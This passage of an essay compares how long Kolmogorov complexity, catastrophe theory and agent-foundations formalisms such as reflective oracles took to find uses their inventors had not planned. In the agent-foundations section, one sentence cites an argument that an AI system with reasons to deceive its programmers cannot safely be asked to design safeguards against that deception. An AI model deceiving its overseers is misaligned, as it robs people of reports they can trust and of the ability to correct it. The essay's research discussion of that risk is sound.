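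The instructions for decoding the new description also take up space, and they could easily use more than 11 bits. Li and Vitányi avoid this problem by measuring complexity on a machine with the decoding instructions built in. The proof that incompressible strings exist works for any machine, so the result holds for 1,000 players and not only for very large numbers of players.

The same argument works without any programs. There are fewer than 2²²⁰ ways to choose 22 players in order. Each choice fixes 231 games and leaves 499,269 free, so fewer than 2⁴⁹⁹⁴⁸⁹ tournaments contain an orderly group of 22. There are 2⁴⁹⁹⁵⁰⁰ tournaments in all, so fewer than one in 2,048 contains such a group. Li and Vitányi concede that one can often convert their proofs in this way. In *Compressibility and probabilistic proofs* (2018), Alexander Shen proves a similar small theorem three times, in terms of probability,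 counting and compression, and remarks that "these three arguments are the same". Multiplying the probabilities by the number of possible objects gives the counting proof, and taking logarithms of the counts gives the compression proof.

The tournament theorem was not new either. Paul Erdős and Leo Moser had published a slightly stronger form in 1964, the year before Kolmogorov's paper. For 1,000 players, their version also excludes an orderly group of 21, because it does not round the length of a name up to a whole number of bits. The other three main examples in Li and Vitányi's paper were also known theorems, and Nicholas Pippenger had proved two of them in 1977 using Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of average information. The examples are good evidence that the method is pleasant to use, but they do little to show that combinatorics needed it.

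### Moser's proof

The local lemma, which Erdős and László Lovász proved in 1975, applies when many things could go wrong, but each is unlikely and depends on only a few of the others. It guarantees that everything can go right at once. For example, suppose a puzzle has many yes-or-no variables and a long list of conditions, each of which forbids one combination of values for ten of the variables. If no condition shares variables with too many others, the puzzle has a solution, however long the list is. But solutions may be so rare that finding one by random guessing would take impractically long, and the original proof gave no faster method.

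In 1991 József Beck found a fast algorithm for puzzles with much less overlap between conditions than the lemma allows. Others gradually narrowed the gap, and Robin Moser (2008), in *A constructive proof of the Lovász Local Lemma*, closed it except for a constant factor. His algorithm starts with random values. When it finds a condition that fails, it gives that condition's ten variables new random values. It then does the same for any failing condition that shares a variable with that one, and so on.

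A repair can break other conditions, so it is not obvious that the algorithm ever stops. While preparing to present the paper at a conference in 2009, Moser thought of a simple proof that it does. Shen gives a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each condition shares variables with at most 128 conditions, counting itself, and each repair uses ten new random bits. Only one combination of values makes a condition fail, so anyone who knows which condition failed also knows the values of its ten variables then. Anyone with the final values and a log of the repairs can therefore work backwards to reconstruct all the random bits.

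The log is short because each new repair in a chain involves a neighbour of a condition that the algorithm is still working on. Seven bits identify one of 128 neighbours, and two more record where repairs begin and end, so the log grows by nine bits for every ten random bits the algorithm uses. In a puzzle with 500 variables, a chain of 520 repairs would use 5,200 random bits, and the log and final values would encode them in 5,180. Only about one string in a million can be encoded in 20 fewer bits, so the chain will almost certainly end before it reaches 520 repairs.

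Lance Fortnow, who was at the talk, posted *A Kolmogorov Complexity Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* on 2 June 2009. In his version the algorithm takes its random bits from a single incompressible string, and running for too long would compress that string. Richard Lipton described the talk the same day in *Moser's Method of Bounding a Program Loop* without mentioning Kolmogorov complexity. He imagined Alice sending Bob a random string in fewer bits than it contains, which information theory rules out. In August Terence Tao named the technique in *Moser's entropy compression argument*. He used Shannon's entropy and noted that Kolmogorov complexity would also work.

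One commenter under Fortnow's post could not see why people credited Kolmogorov complexity with arguments that looked like "straight information theory". Another liked being able to choose one string at the start and then forget about randomness. That is a good reason to prefer Fortnow's version, but the first commenter is right about the credit. Moser's written proof uses neither Kolmogorov complexity nor information theory. He counts the possible records of a long run and shows that there are too few for such a run to be likely. His talk relied on entropy, which dates from 1948, so his proof is at best a doubtful use of Kolmogorov complexity.

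### Is it only counting?

A use counts as unplanned here only if people could not easily do the work without the formalism. To test this, we can compare what happened when people worked on the same problem with and without Kolmogorov complexity. This is a better test than whether a counting proof exists, since Arabic numerals are useful even though people can do any multiplication in Roman numerals.

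The theory does fairly well on this test. In 1982 Li and Yaacov Yesha used many pages of counting to prove that a simple machine with two reading heads cannot search a text for a given word. Seiferas suggested using Kolmogorov complexity, which shortened the proof to less than a page. The Harrison–Ibarra conjecture is stronger evidence, because the older methods had failed to prove it fully.

But some results of this kind were proved without Kolmogorov complexity. Paul Beame used a different method to prove lower bounds on adding numbers in parallel, which he presented at the same conference where Li and Yesha presented similar results using Kolmogorov complexity. In 1987 Maass, Georg Schnitger and Endre Szemerédi used combinatorial arguments to settle a remaining question about one-tape and two-tape machines. Li and Vitányi judge that their results on tapes, stacks and queues would be "formidable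 without Kolmogorov complexity", but they are the method's chief promoters and hardly neutral.

The simpler proofs can also be less precise. Buhrman and colleagues give a short proof that finding the more common symbol in a string of n bits takes about 2n/3 comparisons on average. Its margin of error grows roughly as the square root of n, whereas the margin in an older and harder proof grows only as the logarithm of n.

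Something similar happened with entropy compression, the method that came out of Moser's talk. In *The Local Cut Lemma*, Anton Bernshteyn (2016) identifies the first new theorem in combinatorics for which entropy compression gave a better bound than a direct use of the local lemma. According to the theorem, if each position in a sequence has its own list of four permitted symbols, it is always possible to choose symbols so that no block occurs twice in a row, as "alf" does in "alfalfa". The survey *Nonrepetitive graph colouring* (2020) describes the extension of this problem from sequences to networks as a key test case for the method.

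Yet Matthieu Rosenfeld (2020), in *Another approach to non-repetitive colorings of graphs of bounded degree*, eventually proved the result about four symbols by counting, in a few lines. Suppose there are C good sequences of a certain length, and the number has at least doubled with each symbol so far. Adding one more symbol gives 4C candidates, and the bad ones are those that now end in a repeated block. If the block has length i, deleting its second copy loses no information and leaves a good sequence i − 1 symbols shorter than the C sequences. Because of the doubling, there are at most C/2ⁱ⁻¹ of those. Adding up C + C/2 + C/4 and so on for all block lengths gives fewer than 2C bad candidates. More than 2C good sequences remain, so the number has at least doubled again.

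Rosenfeld's method appears to be as strong as entropy compression for problems of this kind, and its proofs are shorter, but it does not provide an algorithm for finding the sequences. He presents it as closely related to entropy compression, and for sequences it is almost the same as an older technique. The problem arguably never required information theory, but the general counting method came eleven years after Moser's talk, when others had already obtained many of the results by compression.

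### How the lag changes

Counting from Kolmogorov's paper of 1965, the lag depends on which use one accepts.

| First use accepted | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Barzdin's paper | 1968 | 3 |
| Paul's new proof of a known lower bound | 1979 | 14 |
| Proof that one tape needs the square of the time to imitate two | 1984 | 19 |
| Li and Vitányi's paper on combinatorics | 1994 | 29 |
| Moser's talk and Fortnow's version of it | 2009 | 44 |

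Counting from Solomonoff's 1960 technical report would add five years to each figure. The combinatorics figure would fall to 25 years if the count stopped at 1990, when Li and Vitányi first gave the tournament proof in a handbook chapter.

The longest lag is the most useful to anyone arguing for patience, but it has the weakest support, since Moser did not use Kolmogorov complexity. The 29-year figure is not much better, because the 1994 paper mainly gave new proofs of old theorems. Barzdin's paper came very early but had little influence on later work. The most defensible lag is 14 years, because the use that Paul began in 1979 has continued since. A reviewer who gave up on the theory in 1977 would have done so two years before Paul's proof. Someone who requires a new theorem, not just a new proof, might prefer a figure in the high teens.

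The mathematics was available long before 1979. Paul's proof depends on the existence of incompressible strings, which follows from a few lines of counting, and Li and Vitányi stress how little of the theory anyone needs to apply it. Maynard Smith had likewise needed only a little game theory. Lower bounds for one-tape machines also existed in the 1960s, so the method already had a problem it could be applied to. The field still lacked someone who knew both subjects and could reach the people working on lower bounds. Barzdin's paper did not reach them, and Paul needed a second attempt.

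## Catastrophe theory: fast uptake followed by decline

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden jumps in systems whose causes change smoothly. The French mathematician René Thom set it out in a book in 1972, and within about five years people had applied it to embryos, stock markets, wars, prison riots and the growth of cities. By comparison, biologists took decades to make use of game theory, and computer scientists took 14 years to adopt Kolmogorov complexity. During the 1980s, most of the applications of catastrophe theory to human behaviour disappeared.

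### A jump with numbers

In a simple example, a ball always rolls to the bottom of the valley it is in while the ground slowly changes shape. The height of the ground at position x is x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx, where a and b are quantities that someone outside the system can vary. The ground is level wherever x³ − ax − b = 0. If a is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and the ball moves smoothly as b changes. If a is 3, there are two valleys separated by a ridge whenever b is between −2 and 2.

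Suppose a stays at 3 while b rises slowly from −2.1. The ball starts in the only valley, on the left. A second valley opens on the right when b passes −2, but the ridge between them keeps the ball on the left, even after the right-hand valley becomes deeper. When b reaches 2, the left-hand valley and the ridge meet at x = −1 and vanish, and the ball rolls to x = 2. If b then decreases, the ball stays on the right until b has fallen to −2, an effect known as hysteresis.

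| b | Position of the ball as b rises | Position of the ball as b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| −1.9 | −1.99 | 1.18 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.99 |
| 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

On a chart of a against b, the points where jumps occur form two curves that meet in a sharp tip, or cusp, so mathematicians call this example the cusp catastrophe.

Thom's theorem explains why the cusp should turn up so often. It applies to any system that settles at the minimum of a smooth function, however many variables the function has, as long as at most four outside quantities control it. Apart from special cases that the slightest disturbance would destroy, the resting points of such a system can merge and vanish in only seven basic ways. With two controls, the only ways are the cusp and the fold, and in the fold a single minimum disappears. Someone who knows that a system minimizes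 something can therefore work out what its jumps look like locally without knowing its equations. The proof was difficult, and Thom relied on Bernard Malgrange and John Mather for much of it. But Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, points out that Hassler Whitney had already found the fold and the cusp in 1955, and that most applications in economics used only those two.

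### From embryos to the stock market

According to *René Thom* (2022), Thom's interest in the subject began with experiments he did in 1959 and 1960 on caustics, bright curves like the one sunlight makes on the surface of a cup of coffee. He then wondered whether the same mathematics might apply to biology. Much of his 1972 book is about how embryos take shape, but in the subtitle he promised a general theory of models.

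Other fields responded quickly. In *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems*, Jones (1975) welcomed the theory as a way to build models that had previously eluded rigorous mathematics. By 1976 researchers had also used it to model the density of cities, the revival of towns in medieval Europe and travellers' choice of transport. According to a popular history published by the National Academies, the theory also inspired a painting by Salvador Dalí.

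The chief promoter of catastrophe theory was Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick. In his 1976 *Scientific American* article, "Catastrophe Theory", he predicted that its most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences. His best-known example was a dog that is both angry and afraid. It may attack or flee but is unlikely to do anything in between, and if its fear slowly grows during an attack, it will at some point suddenly turn and run.

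His model of the stock market, first published in 1974, works the same way. Let x be the rate of change of share prices and b the excess demand for shares. The other control, a, increases with the proportion of shares held by speculators, who buy because prices are rising. Suppose a is 3 and the market is booming. As b falls from 2 almost to −2, prices keep rising but more slowly, with x falling from 2 to about 1. A slight further drop in demand then makes x jump from 1 to −2, which is a crash. If a is 12, the crash takes x from 2 to −4 and is twice as large, consistent with Zeeman's claim that crashes are worse when speculators hold more of the market.

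Zeeman could also explain why markets do not jump back up. Falling prices drive speculators away, which reduces a until there is only one valley. Long-term investors then buy the cheap shares, b increases, and prices recover without a jump. Eventually the speculators return and the cycle begins again.

These numbers are illustrations, and the theorem cannot supply real ones. It determines the shape of the surface only up to smooth stretching, so no one can use it to calculate how many speculators make a market dangerous or when a crash will come.

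### The critique of 1977

The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications in *Nature* in 1977. The same year, *Science* ran an article by Gina Kolata subtitled "The emperor has no clothes". According to Rosser, the critics argued that most of the models were purely qualitative and so of little use, and that the attempts to add numbers were badly done.

The critics most often attacked Zeeman's study of the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison. He used two control variables, alienation and tension. He measured alienation by adding punishments to segregations, and tension by adding sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. He interpreted a scatter of data points as lying on cusp surfaces. The critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory in general, thinks the critics were mostly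 right about this case.

They also objected that the theorem applies only if the system minimizes or maximizes some function. A beam under load settles where its energy is lowest, but no one had shown that a dog or a nation minimizes anything. Zeeman suggested that the brain's stable states could take the place of these minima. But he conceded in the same article that some of those states are repeating cycles, such as the alpha rhythm, and that the seven catastrophes do not cover jumps between cycles. The theorem therefore supported the dog model much less than readers may have supposed. Some modellers had also treated time as one of the controls, which the mathematics does not allow. Rosser notes that John Guckenheimer (1973) had stressed that problem a year after Thom's book appeared.

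Zahler and Sussmann called the stock-market model unscientific because its speculators followed trends instead of forming the rational expectations that most financial economists then attributed to investors.

A year later, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) made a broader criticism in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*. They examined a model of war that Zeeman had built with Carlos Isnard. Its controls are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and x runs from surrender to all-out attack. In the model, a threatened nation makes one concession after another and then suddenly declares war. Sussmann and Zahler argued that the catastrophes in such models merely restate that sudden changes occur.

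That charge is a little unfair. A cusp implies hysteresis as well as a jump, and hysteresis can be tested. For instance, Zeeman predicted that a territorial fish fleeing from a larger rival would turn to fight only when close to its nest, whereas the same fish chasing a rival away would give up farther out. A biologist could measure those two distances and find that the prediction was wrong. The charge does hold against models whose variables no one knew how to measure.

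### The defenders' replies

*Nature* printed several letters in reply. In *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, Poston (1978) wrote that these letters had exposed many errors and misquotations. He added that Zahler and Sussmann had criticized a 1974 application to proteins, which abruptly unfold when heated, without knowing that two later papers had already answered the legitimate objections.

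Zeeman still defended the theory in a letter published in 1994 in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a collection by Michael Atiyah and others. He insisted that the mathematics was rigorous and that the theory had "hundreds of successful scientific applications", and he dismissed the critics as a few journalists and mathematicians who were ignorant of the science. But the main dispute was about whether dogs, prisons and governments satisfied the theorem's assumptions, not whether the theorem was rigorous.

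The critics' objections to Zeeman's stock market model have held up less well, though. After the crash of October 1987, when US share prices fell by 22% in a day, economists became much more willing to assume, as Zeeman had, that some investors follow trends. Rosser finds that models with such investors are now common and increasingly cite Zeeman, although few of them use catastrophe theory.

Unlike Zeeman, Thom accepted in 1983 that the main complaint, that the models were inadequate in practice, was essentially correct. He defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying phenomena. When critics said that he had offered only a metaphor, he took it as a compliment, according to an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014). Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, likewise granted that the practical results were limited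 and valued the theory as a philosophy of nature. It may be reasonable to want this from mathematics, but the sociologists and economists of the 1970s had hoped for something else.

### What survived

Physicists kept using the theory. By 1976 Michael Berry of the University of Bristol had used three-control and four-control catastrophes, known as umbilics, to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, and had confirmed them by experiment. He did not have to guess at a function, because light rays follow paths on which the travel time is stationary, usually a minimum. *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs* (2023) calls the theory very influential in physics, particularly optics, and cites recent applications to chemical reactions that spread through space and to the density of crowds. Mathematicians also extended Thom's work in many directions,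 including to systems with symmetry and systems with random noise.

Research on climate tipping points is not clearly a further success for catastrophe theory, even though a tipping point is often a fold or a cusp. The oceanographer Henry Stommel published a model in 1961, eleven years before Thom's book, in which the Atlantic circulation can be either strong or collapsed, with hysteresis between the two states. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) classifies the climate work as an independent derivation. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) cites Zeeman's article, along with several attacks on it, but a citation does not show that climate scientists needed the theory.

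Ecologists have a better claim to have used the theory fruitfully. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold model of trout in the Great Lakes to study how to keep catches high without collapsing the population. Rosser also describes Florian Wagener's 2003 model of a polluted lake. It depends on a kind of cusp described in Thom's book, but Wagener never mentions catastrophe theory, so some of the decline was evidently in the use of the name rather than the mathematics.

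Catastrophe theory counts as fruitful here if it has a lasting use that Thom did not plan. Its best application is optics, but Thom started from optics, so that use was hardly unplanned. His subtitle, taken literally, would make every use planned. It seems fairer to count as planned only the problems he actually worked on. Some of the uses in physics and ecology then qualify as unplanned, which makes the theory fruitful, with a lag of probably between four and about fourteen years. Its successes are mostly in subjects where researchers could write down the equations first and then look for the catastrophes in them.

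### Two reviews, at five years and at eleven

A reviewer early in 1977, five years after Thom's book, would have been impressed. Thom's theorem had a complete proof, Berry had confirmed his own predictions, and Zeeman reported that experiments on embryos in London and Edinburgh appeared to confirm some of his. People in half a dozen other fields were publishing models. Catastrophe theory had attracted far more outside interest than game theory had after ten years, when many social scientists had lost patience with it, or Kolmogorov complexity had after twelve, when hardly anyone outside the field used it. Both theories later found more secure uses outside physics than catastrophe theory has today.

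Johnson and Lacher (1983) reviewed the theory close to the twelve-year mark. Their report, *Catastrophe Theory*, advised the US Office of Naval Research and drew on consultations with mathematicians, statisticians and administrators. In an overview for them, the mathematician Ian Stewart, who had co-written a textbook on the theory, called the methods in physics "successful and sound". But he described most models in the social sciences as speculative and said that few papers had tested them against data. In 1976, seven years before the review, Zeeman had looked forward to such tests "in the coming decade" and said that only then could anyone judge the method's true worth.

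Johnson and Lacher saw little reason to pay for more work on the seven basic catastrophes, since that theory was essentially complete. They recommended supporting applications in the social sciences for three to five years, but only if the applicants named their variables and explained which ones they could measure and how. They also quoted a 1979 Navy report that had concluded it was "far too early to dismiss the theory". The extra time made little difference in the social sciences. In 2003 Rosser could find hardly any paper from the previous decade in a leading economics journal that mentioned catastrophe theory.

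Early enthusiasm from outsiders is therefore weak evidence of lasting use, at least when a theory is as easy to borrow as this one was. A sociologist could draw a cusp over any abrupt change without measuring anything. Thom complained in 1994 that mathematicians did not read such papers and specialists in the other field could not follow them, so few readers could object. Berry's experiments were much better evidence, and a reviewer in 1976 could have found them by asking which predictions anyone had tested.

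Catastrophe theory is a single case, and people remember it partly because its rise was so public, while most failed theories are forgotten. It still suggests some caution in judging agent foundations by its record. If a rush of outside interest is only weak evidence for a theory, the lack of such interest after twelve years is not strong evidence against agent foundations.

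## Agent foundations from 2014 to 2026

Agent foundations has produced at least six formalisms since MIRI published its agenda in 2014. The reflective oracle, from 2015, has been used most widely outside MIRI. Researchers at Google used it in November 2025 in a theory of how learning agents interact, and others have applied it to an old problem in economics and to the theory of prediction. Most of these uses are fairly close to what the oracle's inventors intended.

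### What the founders expected

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, described progress on safe AI as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He used causation as his example in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers argued for centuries about how to learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that finds them in seconds.

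Muehlhauser thought that people had already turned a few pieces of the alignment problem into mathematics. One was Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that reasoners who know they think alike should cooperate. But he warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they easily leave something out. For example, some sophisticated thinkers had claimed that Solomonoff's theory solved the problem of induction, but he thought it did not quite solve it.

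The theory of causation developed less neatly than he described. A commenter on MIRI's essay objected that the biologist Sewall Wright had already solved the problem for linear relationships. Wright did that work in the 1920s, so the mathematical stage lasted about 70 years.

In Muehlhauser's picture, every use of the theory is planned, because the engineers build what the philosophers were asking for. Soares and Fallenstein took the same view in their 2014 agenda. Besides preferring focused problems, they looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. They argued that an AI system skilled at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but that it would be reckless to ask a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to prevent such deception.

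Soares and Fallenstein did not expect ordinary AI research to produce the theory. An agent that reasons causally would betray an exact copy of itself, but such reasoning might still be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system, and engineers might build one with methods that nobody properly understood. Soares and Fallenstein allowed from the start that people could build powerful AI without their mathematics, so its absence from today's systems does not contradict them. But this position gave up the most obvious way to prove the field's worth, which was to help engineers build better products.

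Part of their case for starting early was that a missing idea is hard to see in advance. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a calculating machine works because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no position on a chessboard dictates the next move. Shannon's tree of possible moves removed this difficulty, even though the full tree is far too large for any computer to search.

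### Seven lines of work

MIRI's researchers and their collaborators developed most of the field's main ideas before MIRI withdrew from this kind of research.

| Line of work | Year | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Program-based cooperation | 2014 | Programs that can read each other's code cooperate when they can prove that the other will |
| Reflective oracles | 2015 | Programs consult a device about other programs that consult the same device |
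| Logical induction | 2016 | A reasoner gives probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and improves them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited sums from it |
| Functional decision theory | 2017 | An agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs |
| Embedded agency | 2019 | A survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about |
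| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | An agent uses sets of probability distributions, because the world is too complicated to capture in one |
| Finite factored sets | 2021 | A method infers which events came first from which quantities are statistically independent |

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of embedded agency is informal, so embedded agency is not a formalism. Functional decision theory is only partly formal, because there is no agreed mathematical account of what would have happened if a fixed procedure had produced a different output.

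Program-based cooperation is a good example of what the field counts as a result. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. The two programs cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If X is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes X true. The programs can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove X. No opponent can exploit them, because they cooperate only after proving that the opponent will too. Mihály Bárász and his colleagues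 published this work in 2014 and also wrote a program that plays such games.

### How a reflective oracle works

Ordinary game theory describes the players separately from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted a theory in which an opponent is part of an agent's surroundings, like a rock or a cloud.

The obvious way to do this fails. In matching pennies, the first player tries to match the second, who tries to avoid a match. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each predicts the other by running it, neither ever finishes. A cleverer method would not let both succeed either. If the first were definitely going to show heads, the second would foresee this and show tails, and the first would foresee that and show tails as well. A halting oracle, an imagined device that can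 tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would not help, because players with access to it would no longer be ordinary programs, and it gives no answers about programs that use the oracle.

A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always finish and output either 0 or 1, there are three rules:

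1. If the probability is above p, the oracle always answers yes.
2. If it is below p, the oracle always answers no.
3. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The third rule prevents contradictions. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Its chance of outputting 1 is therefore the chance that the oracle answers no.

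| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always no |
| 70% | 30% | Always no |
| 50% | 50% | Yes or no, at any odds |
| 30% | 70% | Always yes |
| 0% | 100% | Always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent. In the second row, for instance, the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, but the rules require it to always answer no. The oracle must therefore answer by tossing a fair coin. The odds are even only because the program asked whether its probability of outputting 1 was above 0.5. If it had asked about 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

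An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two options with expected payoffs A and B, both between 0 and 1. It writes a test program that outputs 1 with probability (A − B + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when A is larger than B. It then asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes the first option if the answer is yes.

Suppose two such agents, Ann and Bob, play matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Let q be the probability that Bob shows heads. Ann expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so her test program outputs 1 with probability q. If q is above one half, she always shows heads. But then Bob always shows tails, which makes q zero. If q is below one half, Ann always shows tails and Bob always shows heads, which makes q one. So q must be one half. Bob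 will mix his choices only if he is indifferent, which requires Ann to show heads half the time too. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and neither player has assumed that the other is rational or even exists.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads them to it. Conversely, they used the existence of Nash equilibria to derive oracles for finite lists of questions. For simple games, reflective oracles are little more than a restatement of Nash's theorem, but they also apply to agents in worlds that nobody has described as games.

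The oracle has two drawbacks that matter later. First, when a program may run forever without giving any output, the oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.6. Second, no program can compute the whole oracle, although a computer can work out the answers for some finite lists of questions. At best, a program can produce successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, without ever showing how close they are.

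### The grain of truth problem

The oracle's first important use was on a problem from economics. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and learn about each other by updating probabilities. They showed that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gave some positive probability, however small, to what the others would actually do. They called this probability a grain of truth.

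This condition is surprisingly hard to satisfy. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might be using, and works out the best reply. That reply may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may then be missing from the first player's list. The theory needs a large list that already contains the best replies to itself. Economists and mathematicians published several impossibility results between 1997 and 2005, and found only small lists that worked.

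Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein offered a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their list contains every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. Such a program can use the oracle to predict what the other players are likely to do and work out a best reply, so the best replies are also on the list. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It concentrated on players who do not know the rules of the game, and who pick one of their hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true.

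Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof that, in a repeated game with known rules, players who simply maximize their expected payoff approach a Nash equilibrium. This is a little surprising, because many equilibria require players to randomize, and nothing about maximizing expected payoff calls for that. The paper also covers games with unknown rules, and a computer can approximate its strategies in the limit.

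This is a real achievement, and it clearly depends on the oracle. Economists had posed the problem 22 years before the oracle existed. It is harder to decide whether the use was unplanned. The 2015 paper covered only single-round games and did not mention the grain of truth, but it was already about players who model each other. The people involved also overlap. Taylor helped invent the oracle and is an author of both later papers, and Fallenstein is an author of the first of these. It would be fairer to call this an extension of the planned use than a new use.

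### Google's theory of multi-agent learning

The most prominent use came from a different group, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and eleven colleagues, most of them at Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. The usual methods assume that the environment's rules stay the same. That assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that are also learning, as it would if AI systems negotiated on behalf of different people.

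In their theory, an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. Shorter programs get higher prior probability, as in Solomonoff's theory of induction. A program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones, because it can use the same code for both. The agent therefore starts out expecting that others may resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs.

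That changes what it does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability s, whatever it chooses, it expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against an exact copy, s is 1 and the agent cooperates. An agent that sees no connection between the two choices always defects.

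The main theorem states that such agents, if their hypotheses include the truth, approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about everything that actually happens. They can still be badly wrong about things that never happen. An agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, and because it never changes, it never finds out whether that is true. Meulemans and his colleagues prove that for every environment and every set of fixed, non-random strategies, some set of beliefs makes those strategies an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee good decisions.

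The paper has to show that the agent's hypotheses can include the truth. No computer could run an agent that considers every program, so a universe containing such an agent would not be among the agent's hypotheses. This is the grain of truth problem again, now with the agent inside the universe. The paper gives two solutions with different strengths, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

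| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How likely is this program to output 1? | How likely is the next bit to be 1, averaged over all universes? |
| Programs that never finish | It fills the gap arbitrarily | It leaves them out of the prediction |
| Prior beliefs | Agents may have different ones | All agents share the same ones |
| Planning | Without limit | A fixed number of steps ahead |

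Much of the paper needs neither device, because the definitions of the new equilibria and the theorems about reaching them simply assume a grain of truth. The oracle shows that this assumption can hold for a very broad range of universes, including every one that a computer could simulate. Without such a proof, the theorems might not apply to anything. Meulemans and his colleagues call the oracle a landmark construction, although they describe their own results about it as minimal extensions of earlier ones. The reflective universal inductor also draws heavily on the oracle. Both devices give accurate answers about systems that consult them and avoid paradox by randomizing in borderline cases.

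This is the best evidence so far that agent foundations is useful to people who did not create it. A team at Google took both a formalism and a way of posing the problem from the field, and used them to study learning and cooperation rather than alignment. But the team used the oracle for the purpose its inventors intended, which was to model agents that predict each other. The team was also not entirely separate from earlier work, since one member, Marcus Hutter, co-wrote the paper by Wyeth and colleagues and devised AIXI, the idealized learning agent on which both papers build. In 2009 he had listed a general version of the grain of truth problem among his own field's open problems, six years before there was an oracle to solve it with. The paper shows that the formalism works for its intended use and that outsiders have noticed it, but not that the oracle fits problems its inventors never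 considered.

### Prediction without other agents

A better candidate for an unplanned use involves no other agents. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) asks whether an ideal predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what it sees. For example, every second bit in a sequence might repeat the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00, while the first bit of each pair follows no rule. Half of the bits are then perfectly predictable, but Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this. Someone who knows its predictions can choose the first bit of each pair so that its predictions of the second stay uncertain forever.

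Kusum proves that a version of the predictor with access to a reflective oracle does learn the rule. Her proof compares it with a second predictor that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the first predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The second predictor is a program that uses the oracle, so it is already among the first one's hypotheses. An ideal predictor of this kind can exceed the total error of any of its hypotheses by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The second predictor does better only on the bits that the rule covers, so the first one's errors on those bits must shrink to zero.

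The proof also covers rules that give only a range of probabilities for the next bit. If the description of the rule and a fixed overhead together take 100 bits, the predictor will make, on average, fewer than 3,500 forecasts that fall outside the permitted range by more than 0.1, even if the sequence never ends.

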